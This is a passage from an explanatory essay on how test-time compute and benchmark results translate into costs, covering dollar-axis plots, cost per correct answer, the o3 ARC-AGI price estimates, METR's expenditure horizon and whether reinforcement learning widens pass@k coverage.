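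Even if the factor of 10,000 is correct, it is a relative increase, and a large relative increase in a small expense can add little to the total. In Ord's example, if reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of the original training for o1 and 10% for o3, the tenfold increase raised the total training cost by only about 9%. OpenAI would have paid that once, whereas getting the same improvement from three times as many reasoning tokens would have tripled the cost of every answer. This advantage ends when reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, which xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested was the case at that company in July 2025. Another tenfold increase from that point multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

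## Converting the compute axis into dollars

Customers pay for test-time compute again with every question, so a plot is easier to judge when its horizontal axis is in dollars. If the evaluator reports tokens by type, a reader can make the conversion:

1. For each call to the model, find the number of new input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens. Hidden reasoning counts as output.
2. Multiply each number by its price on a stated date, and add the results.
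3. Add up all the calls in an attempt, plus any charges for tools such as web search.
4. Add up all the attempts at a task, including the failures, plus the cost of any verifier.
5. Divide the benchmark's total by the number of tasks to get the cost per task, or by the number of tasks solved to get the cost per solved task.

The agent in the earlier example writes 20,000 tokens and reads 480,000 over twenty steps, but only 43,000 of the tokens it reads are new. If a million tokens cost $2 as new input, $0.20 as cached input and $12 as output, the attempt costs 8.6 cents for new input, 8.7 cents for cached input and 24 cents for output, or about 41 cents in total. Without caching, it would cost $1.20.

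Web searches might add 5 cents and a verifier 4 cents, which brings the attempt to 50 cents. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $200, or $2 per task. If the system solves 40 of the tasks, the cost is $5 per solved task. Counting only the output tokens of a single attempt would give a cost of 24 cents.

Real prices can also depend on prompt length and on whether the input is cached. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, reports that Google's rates for Gemini Pro change to $4 per million tokens for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $18 for output once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. For two OpenAI models, the paper uses the charge returned with each request instead of calculating the cost. Where a service didn't report token use, the paper lists the cost as unknown.

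People who run an open model on their own hardware have no price per token, but they can calculate one from the hourly rent for such hardware and the number of tokens it processes per second. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) measured each model's speed on one NVIDIA H200 chip, priced the chip at $3.49 an hour, and added the fees for outside models that its own model called as tools. At 1,000 tokens a second, for example, a million tokens would take about 17 minutes and cost 97 cents in chip time.

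Hidden reasoning is usually the largest expense on single-question benchmarks. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. On long agent tasks, the largest expense is often input tokens.

### Cost per correct answer

A cheap attempt is a poor bargain if it is usually wrong. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct answer to a question as

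cost of one attempt / chance that the attempt is correct.

If a model succeeds on one attempt in five, it needs five attempts on average to get a correct answer. At 2 cents per attempt, each correct answer costs 10 cents. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

The formula assumes that a reliable verifier recognises the right answer when it arrives, so that the user can stop there.

Cost per correct answer also depends on whether the evaluator divides cost by accuracy before or after averaging across questions. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and the model's chances on three questions are 60%, 20% and 1%. One attempt at each costs $3 and yields 0.81 right answers on average, or $3.70 per right answer. Repeating attempts until the model gets each question right would cost $1.67, $5 and $100 on average, for a mean of $35.56 per question. The first figure mostly reflects the easy question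 and the second mostly reflects the hard one, so an axis labeled "cost per correct answer" needs a note on how the evaluator calculated it.

Erol and colleagues calculated costs for ten models from 2024 and early 2025, and allowed a paid human expert to take over any problem where the expert was cheaper. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's o1 cost 1.9 cents a problem, about 400 times as much as the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2024, o1 was cheaper, with problems costing an average of $2.85 with o1 available and $15.33 with the Llama model, which failed so often that the expert had to do much of the work.

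Majority voting rarely improved accuracy enough to justify its cost in their tests. The o1 scores on AIME (74% with one attempt, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts) suggest why. If every attempt costs the same, voting costs 57 times as much per right answer as a single attempt, and each additional right answer costs the same as 700 attempts. That may still be worth paying when a wrong answer is expensive and no verifier exists.

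### When the cheaper model costs more

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, give the example of an AIME question about a lottery, which two models answered correctly by much the same method:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
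| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

Gemini 3 Flash cost less than a quarter as much per token as GPT-5.2 but used twelve times as many tokens, so its right answer cost about 2.6 times as much. Flash would be the cheaper source of right answers to this question only if GPT-5.2 succeeded less than 39% as often as Flash.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how common such reversals are by comparing the listed prices of eight models with what the models cost on whole benchmarks. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%) across nine benchmarks. A revised version from May added agent tasks, for a total of 12 benchmarks, and the share of reversals rose to 32%.

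The main cause of the reversals was the amount of reasoning. When the team set the price of reasoning tokens to zero in the March data, the average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8. In the revised version, the number of steps also mattered, because one model could take ten times as many steps as another on the same task. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found a similar pattern, with open models using 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions.

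In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, despite its lower listed price. The gap is less surprising given that Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran Haiku without extended reasoning, while Gemini reasoned at length. Gemini cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason.

The count of reversals also depends on the definition of "listed price". The study added the input price to the output price, but few real tasks use equal numbers of input and output tokens. As Moon notes, the study also ran each model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. A reversal therefore shows a higher bill, which may have paid for more correct answers.

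The cost of a single question is hard to predict. In the study, three models each answered every AIME question six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and the largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini. Averaging over a whole benchmark removes much of this variation, so a dollar axis is more reliable for a benchmark's total than for any one question.

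### The o3 result on ARC-AGI

One of the most widely discussed test-time compute plots came from a December 2024 preview of OpenAI's o3 model, tested on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. The benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, had already warned in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that for systems with variable compute "there is no objective way to report a single benchmark score".

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the compute. The best o1 score on the same chart was about 32%. ARC Prize called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that GPT-4 could not have matched it with more compute.

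In his essay for Forethought, Ord objected that the chart couldn't support a comparison of o3 with o1, because the two models weren't tested at the same budget. Compared with o1 at its low setting, o3 used more than ten times as much compute at its lower setting and more than 1,000 times as much at its higher setting. The chart's logarithmic axis made the gap look modest. Ord thought o3 probably performed better for the same money, since its dots seemed to lie on a different trend, but he called the data weak evidence.

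OpenAI had also trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The o1 models on the chart had no such training, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without it. An unknown part of the rise from 32% therefore came from training on this type of puzzle.

ARC Prize's remark about GPT-4 also needs qualifying. Its September post describes a system by AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs for each puzzle and a checker tested them against the puzzle's examples. That system scored 43%, compared with 5% to 9% for GPT-4o alone. More compute helped the older model a great deal, though not enough to match o3.

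The cost figures have changed twice since then, although the number of tokens has stayed the same. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize borrowed prices from other models. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first estimate for a run on the 400 public puzzles, which was $6,677. That run used 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model, and Sherwood News reported that a puzzle might have cost up to $30,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to the $80 per million that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. Applying the three prices to the token counts for the 100 unpublished puzzles gives these costs:

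| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The tenfold revision was mostly temporary, and the figure of $30,000 a puzzle is based on a price that ARC Prize has abandoned. One line of its results still seems to use that higher price, listing $66,772 for the run that first appeared as $6,677. None of the prices is exact, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

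The cost ratio between the two settings doesn't depend on the price. At the December 2025 rate, the run with six samples cost about $35 per solved puzzle and the run with 1,024 samples about $5,200, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The second run solved about 12 more puzzles for $453,000 more, or about $38,000 for each extra puzzle.

### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

Ord's essay also estimated how long the 87.5% score would take to become affordable. It put the cost at about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3, a thousandfold gap. Each year, better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed by a factor of about three, and the price of compute had been falling by a factor of about 1.4. Together they cut costs about fourfold a year, so the gap would take five years to close. Ord concluded that the chart showed what OpenAI should be able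 to offer at ordinary cost around 2030, not what three months of progress had delivered.

Newer measurements point to an earlier date. In the Epoch AI article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in about 2.7 years, in the second half of 2027. By December 2026, two years after the test, the $4,560 puzzle would cost about $27.

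That $27 is a projection, and ARC-AGI may not follow the average. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and costs on the games fell more slowly, by 7- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take 3 to 3.5 years. The rate of decline also slowed over time, from 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At 13-fold a year, a tenfold error in the starting price moves the date by only about eleven months.

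The price of lower scores on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen fast. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 21% for about 5 cents a puzzle, while o1-pro, released within months of it, needed about $11 for a comparable result, or about 220 times as much. Newer models are also cheap to run on the benchmark, with Chen, Zhang and colleagues paying about 17 cents a puzzle for GPT-5.2 and 21 cents for Claude Opus 4.6. Their study analyses cost separately from accuracy, so these figures don't show what an 87.5% score costs.

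Estimates of the rate of decline vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that the price per token of models that reached a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it didn't account for how many tokens each model used. In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimated that the full cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In one of its examples, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

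*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Across 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers, the price per token for models of the same quality roughly halved each year. Zhu measures price changes across the market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches each score. Zhu's estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those suspected of contamination, where models may have seen the answers in training, changed the estimated annual rate by two-thirds.

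Contamination could distort any of these rates, because a small, cheap model can score well if it has learned the benchmark's answers. Epoch AI raises a related concern that distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. For a user with unusual tasks, the cost of a given level of ability has probably fallen less than the cost of a given benchmark score.

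### Why the best score can cost more each year

Zhu also found that the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. This is compatible with the cost of reaching a fixed score falling 13-fold each year.

When a plot of score against dollars gains new dots every year, the cost of a fixed score can fall while the cost of the best score rises. The leftmost dot at a fixed score, say 50%, shows the lowest cost of reaching that score, and it moves left over time. The highest dot shows the cost of the best score, and it may move up and to the right. For example, a score of 50% might cost $10 a question this year and $1 next year, while the best score goes from 80% at $100 a question to 90% at $300.

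Epoch AI lists several changes that push the leftmost dots further left: smaller models that match older large ones, software that generates tokens more efficiently, cheaper chips, and training that makes reasoning more concise. The highest dot moves right because developers use the savings to attempt harder problems, many of which need a lot of steps. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices at the top are also high because a company can briefly charge a premium when only its model reaches a certain level.

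A dollar axis therefore needs a date. If the plot also gives token counts, a reader can recalculate the costs at current prices, but the result will still overstate what a score costs today if a newer model reaches it with fewer tokens. Cost cut-offs can also remove the most expensive scores from a plot. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a rule that would exclude a run like o3's at $456,000.

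### Cost as a fraction of human cost

A model may cost more to run because it is completing larger tasks. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons for the rising cost of the best models: they complete tasks that would take a person longer, and they cost more to run on a given task, relative to what a person would charge for it.

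Suppose last year's model could do a one-hour job for $2 when a person would charge $50, and this year's can do a ten-hour job for $20 when a person would charge $500. The model's cost has grown tenfold, but it is still 4% of the person's. If the horizontal axis shows dollars, the progress seems to come from spending more. If it shows the fraction of human cost instead, the new point lies directly above the old one. Greenblatt would call this progress inference scaling only if that fraction had gone up.

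Greenblatt expects a model's costs to grow in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's do, until tasks approach the limit of the model's ability. Beyond that point, extra compute helps much less. In areas where answers are easy to check, for instance, doubling the length of task a model can do might take eight times the compute. With a better model, costs stay proportional up to longer tasks. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but the charts in the post use invented data, so they only illustrate the claim.

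By this standard, the o3 result is a clear case of inference scaling. The puzzles were no bigger than the ones o1 had attempted, and o3 cost about 5 times as much as a person when it used six samples and about 900 times as much when it used 1,024.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer reasoning productive, so customers pay for the gains with every use. Ord has also examined how the cost of running models on METR's tasks changed as the models' time horizons grew. Epoch AI objects that this analysis includes only models that were the most capable available when they came out, so it leaves out how cheap the same tasks became afterwards. Greenblatt's point weakens the inference that AI labour is losing its price advantage over human labour, but the cost Ord describes remains, because a customer with a fixed budget still has to find $20 instead of $2.

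A commenter on Greenblatt's post proposed comparing how quickly costs and time horizons double. If the cost of running the best models doubled every four months while their time horizons doubled every seven, their cost as a fraction of human cost would be rising and Ord's concern would be justified. If the two doubled at the same pace, Greenblatt would be right about the trend.

The human cost is an estimate. For the same ARC-AGI puzzles, ARC Prize puts it at $5 and Ord at $3. Erol and colleagues multiply an expert's hourly pay by the time a problem should take, and assume the expert is nearly always right. The model's cost has to include failed attempts. A model that costs 4% as much as a person per attempt but succeeds only half the time costs 8% as much per success, not counting the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

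## Comparing two models' curves

Where two models' curves cover the same range of compute, a vertical line through both gives each model's score at any point in that range. Where the ranges don't overlap, as with o3 and o1 on ARC-AGI, a difference in height may come from compute alone. Suppose a model scores 5% with 1,000 tokens per question, 20% with 10,000, 50% with 100,000 and 72% with a million. If a chart labeled the two lower points "version 1" and the two higher ones "version 2", the best score would seem to have more than tripled between versions, from 20% to 72%, although both are the same model.

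Two models whose curves don't overlap in compute can still be compared if one scores higher with less compute. Its lead is real as long as extra compute wouldn't lower its score. A dot above and to the left of another is therefore good evidence of a better model, but a dot above and to the right isn't, because the extra compute may explain the higher score.

The overlap also depends on the x-axis unit. If each model has a constant price per token, converting a log-x plot from tokens to dollars slides each curve sideways by a fixed distance. This shift can erase or reverse one model's efficiency lead, but it can't change the highest score either model reaches.

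### Two gaps between the same curves

In the table below, the old model has the invented scores from above, extended to 10 million tokens. The new model reaches each of the old model's scores with a tenth of the tokens.

| Tokens per question | Old model | New model | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 100,000 | 50% | 72% | 22 points |
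| 1,000,000 | 72% | 76% | 4 points |
| 10,000,000 | 76% | 77% | 1 point |

The horizontal gap, the difference in compute needed for the same score, is a factor of ten throughout. The vertical gap, the difference in score at the same compute, ranges from 1 point to 30. A developer could truthfully announce that the new model scores 30 points higher, scores 1 point higher, or needs a tenth of the compute. The vertical gap is widest where the curves are steep, so it depends partly on the compute budget the evaluator chose.

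The horizontal gap has the opposite weakness. Where the curve is flat, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the token ratio. If the new model's true score at a million tokens were 74% instead of 76%, the old model would match it with about 3 million tokens, and the saving would fall from tenfold to about threefold. The same two-point error at 10,000 tokens would only reduce the saving from tenfold to about 8.6-fold.

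The vertical gap between the curves matters to a user with a fixed compute budget per question, while the horizontal gap matters to one who needs a certain accuracy and wants to use as little compute as possible.

### Shift, slope and ceiling

In the essay for Forethought, Ord distinguishes three ways in which a newer model's curve can improve on an older one's.

A leftward shift means that the compute needed for every score falls by the same factor, as in the table. Ord sees such a shift on the ARC-AGI chart between the pre-release versions of o1 and the released ones, which reached a given score for roughly a third of the cost. Such a saving is useful, but its benefit is limited when costs grow exponentially with the score. On a line that rises 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, a threefold saving raises the score at a given amount of compute by about 14 points.

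With a steeper slope, the compute saving grows as the score rises. If the slope doubles, a gain that used to take 100 times as much compute takes 10 times, and one that took 10,000 times as much takes 100. Ord compares this to alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets a game-playing program skip moves that can't affect its choice. The compute needed still rises exponentially, but the technique halves the exponent.

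A new model with a higher ceiling can reach scores that the old one can't. If the old model levels off at 40% and the new one at 80%, the old model can't reach 60% on any budget, so the horizontal gap at that score is infinite. METR sees some reason to think that new models typically improve by raising the ceiling, with the largest effects at high spending. If so, a single factor such as "ten times cheaper" doesn't summarise the progress between generations.

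A leftward shift is easy to mistake for a steeper slope or a higher ceiling. Both models in the table need ten times as many tokens to go from 20% to 50%, but between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens the new model gains 30 points and the old one 15, so the new curve looks twice as steep. Slopes are therefore best compared over the same range of scores. If the chart stopped at 100,000 tokens, the new model would also seem to have a much higher ceiling, at 72% against 50%.

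### GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4

In June 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example of how leaving out the compute axis can hide a real gain. GPT-5.5 looked barely better than GPT-5.4 when each model ran at its maximum, but it was much better at equal numbers of tokens.

The invented table shows how this can happen. If the old model's top setting uses 10 million tokens and the new model's uses 1 million, both score 76% and a bar chart shows no progress. At 100,000 tokens each, the new model leads by 22 points. The same pattern can arise when both models use equal budgets at their top settings but have nearly reached a common ceiling, for example because the remaining questions have faulty answer keys. Unlike a pair of bars, a curve for each model would distinguish these explanations.

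Comparing the models at their maximum settings is a valid way to see whether the new model can reach a higher score when the amount of compute doesn't matter. The comparison is misleading only when readers take it as a measure of all the progress between the two models.

Brown made the general case for using curves in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. According to the abstract, benchmarks that report a single number obscure trends in both capability and safety. Brown proposed evaluating models with curves of performance against compute. Brown also proposed updating preparedness frameworks, the policies that tie a developer's safety measures to what its models can do, to account for realistic use at high compute.

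### Measures that use more of the curve

In July 2026, METR published a catalogue of ways to turn such curves into a number. Some compare models with each other, and others compare a model with a person, whose score can also be plotted against cost.

| Measure | How to read it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The height of each curve at one budget | Scores are still rising there, so the result depends on the budget |
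| Spending at fixed score | The least money that reaches a chosen score | A model never reaches that score |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money | The agent is ahead at every budget, or the two curves have similar slopes |
| Human-relative cost | A person's cost for a chosen score, divided by the agent's | Either never reaches the score, or the ratio changes with the score chosen |

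Most published results are scores at fixed spending, often without the spending. That is adequate if every curve flattens early.

The expenditure horizon assumes that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, which METR considers typical of most current tasks. If *A*(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and *H*(*x*) is the person's, the horizon is the largest *x* for which *A*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*x*). If the curves are almost parallel where they meet, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. If agents come to beat people at every budget, there is no crossing point to report, but human-relative cost still works.

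### Agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon and applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent about 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind all the records, and corrected its estimates upward because they were lower than the contributors' own. The corrected estimates came to about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

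Six models then worked alone from record 78, a program that trains the network in 85.56 seconds. Each run had 32 chips and spent up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the spending in most runs. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made training about 4% faster.

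GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Their raw curves rose because they tracked the best result so far, which included lucky timings, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again.

In METR's model, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, another run adds little, so a buyer could not collect a $3,300 advantage from each of several runs. The model also implies that earlier work by agents shortens the horizon, and record 78 already included some agent work.

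The size of the horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the models' ranking is roughly preserved, but it reverses at $1,000. Opus 4.8's horizon grows 27-fold between $1,000 and $2,500, a range that the interviews can hardly rule out. The $14,400 figure also exceeds METR's $10,000 limit for a run, so it depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data. The agents' speedups of 1% to 1.5% are much more certain than the horizons.

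An agent with a horizon of $3,300 saves nothing at that point, because a person would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The saving can be larger earlier on the curve. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500, when a person would charge $2,500. Stopping there saves $2,000. If the agent needs another $2,750 to find the next 0.3%, its total is $3,250, which is what a person would charge for 1.3%, so it no longer saves anything. METR therefore also defines a cost saving, which is the largest difference along the curve between what a person would charge and what the agent spends.

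The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth merging into the project. One rejected change, which the maintainer considered brittle, stopped updating part of the network just before it reached the target. The study measured agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much they speed up a person who uses them. It also doesn't cover the more recent Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder points out.

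### How two coverage curves can cross

So far the better model has been better at every budget. With coverage, the ranking often depends on *k*, the number of attempts.

The best-known comparison is between the same model before and after reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model usually starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts each question several times, and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

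Suppose a benchmark has two questions. The base model answers the first correctly in 50% of attempts and the second in 1%, while the trained model answers the first correctly in 90% and the second in 0.1%.

| Attempts | Base model's coverage | Trained model's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 4 | 49% | 50% |
| 8 | 54% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 53% |
| 256 | 96% | 61% |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt and far behind with 256. Ge and colleagues prove that no single question can cause such a crossing, because a model that is more likely to solve a question in one attempt is also more likely to solve it in any other number. The crossing comes from averaging over questions. A small change in a question's success rate *p* changes its coverage by about

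*k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)

times as much. At 256 attempts, this factor is about 20 for a question with *p* = 1% and practically zero for one with *p* = 50%. Gains on easy questions therefore dominate the left of the plot, and losses on hard questions dominate the right.

The training method helps explain why a model may not improve on hard questions. GRPO scores each attempt at a question against the average of its group of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt in the group fails, all the scores equal the average and the question has no effect on the training. With groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time for a question that the model solves 1% of the time. Training on the other questions also makes the model's answers less varied, which can make its rare solutions even rarer.

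### The evidence for a narrower range

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a wide range of open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models with their reinforcement-trained versions on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, Minerva and AIME 2024. They used up to 128 attempts on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23, another competition set. They also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that already had some other training.

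The trained models led with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, but doesn't give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Many readers took this to mean that such training adds no ability. To support their conclusion, the team also showed that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

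In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model themselves with GRPO and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy had more than doubled, while coverage had barely changed. Most of the drop in coverage came later, when single-attempt accuracy was improving little.

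The same experiment weakens the claim that base models always win at large *k*. The team also tried five other training algorithms, and three of the resulting models slightly exceeded the base model's coverage at 256 attempts, reaching 69.2% to 69.7%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six models exceeded the base model, with coverage of 96.4% to 97.4% against its 96.2%. These differences amount to a few problems, so it is more accurate to say that the curves meet than that they cross.

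### Lucky guesses and flawed working

Lucky guesses can inflate coverage even when the answers are numbers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 100% coverage after 8,192 attempts, but picking from the 30 answers at random would reach about 99% after 128. Guessing is harder on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but random picks would still cover about 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts.

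Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a question as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a share τ (tau) of its attempts. They also prove that ordinary coverage is a weighted average of this stricter score over all values of τ, with weights

*k*(1 − τ)^(*k* − 1).

At 256 attempts, 92% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1%, so coverage depends almost entirely on whether the model can solve a question at all, rather than how reliably it does so. On five tasks whose problems differed in type from the training problems, the starting model solved an average of 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. After GRPO training, the averages were 22.7% and 12.0%.

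This makes the trained model's greater reliability visible, but a threshold removes rare real solutions along with lucky guesses. A user with a proof checker could keep those real solutions.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer correctly without any working, which left 18, and the curves still followed the same pattern. They also found this pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. They then read the working behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the models solved. The base model had at least one valid derivation for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

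Another reply is to grade the reasoning on every attempt as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up as usual when only the answer was graded. But when both the answer and the reasoning had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

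The result didn't extend to every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model still caught up within a few attempts, and on Minerva, which has many physics questions, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues also used a model with only 8 billion parameters for grading, although they ran it several times on each answer and checked some of its verdicts by hand. A grader that wrongly rejects terse but valid working would disadvantage the base model.

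The two teams' findings on reasoning conflict less than they seem to. A base model can produce one valid derivation among hundreds of attempts, as Yue and colleagues found on a handful of problems, while many of its other correct answers rest on bad reasoning, as Wen and colleagues found. The two teams also examined different models.

### Longer training, other tasks and teachers

Perhaps the training was too short or too narrow. Wen and colleagues describe a study of prolonged reinforcement learning by researchers who suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before real exploration could begin. After longer training, those researchers found new reasoning patterns but also some loss of coverage. Wen and colleagues also cite a study in which trained models kept a lead at up to 1,024 attempts. In the table above, however, coverage was lower after 450 steps than after 150. So longer training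 alone doesn't widen a model's range, and the outcome seems to depend on the method and the problems.

Whether the curves cross also depends on model size and the type of problem. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the curves on AIME crossed for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter one. Yue and colleagues had found a crossing on AIME with a different 32-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't determine the result. In the cross-domain study, training raised coverage at both sizes on logic puzzles that the base models had probably seen less often. According to the same study, coverage is also sensitive to sampling settings such as temperature.

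*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests a reason for the mixed results. When a model already had the component skills for a task, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and it stayed ahead of the version without reinforcement learning at large *k*. That version caught up by 32 attempts if the model had instead memorised examples of the whole task.

Tasks with tools might allow more room for new combinations. In Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, a small model answered questions by searching a set of documents. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the starting model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 81, and the gap grew with more attempts. This evidence is thin because the trained model solved only five questions that the starting model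 missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time by chance. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to questions that need dependent searches, but training also gained five questions and lost one among those with two independent searches.

Adding a stronger model as a teacher produces much clearer gains. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a teacher's written solutions, raised the entire coverage curve. Cai and colleagues combined a small amount of distillation with reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised coverage at 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting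 models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The limit therefore applies to a training recipe, not to all reinforcement learning, though some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

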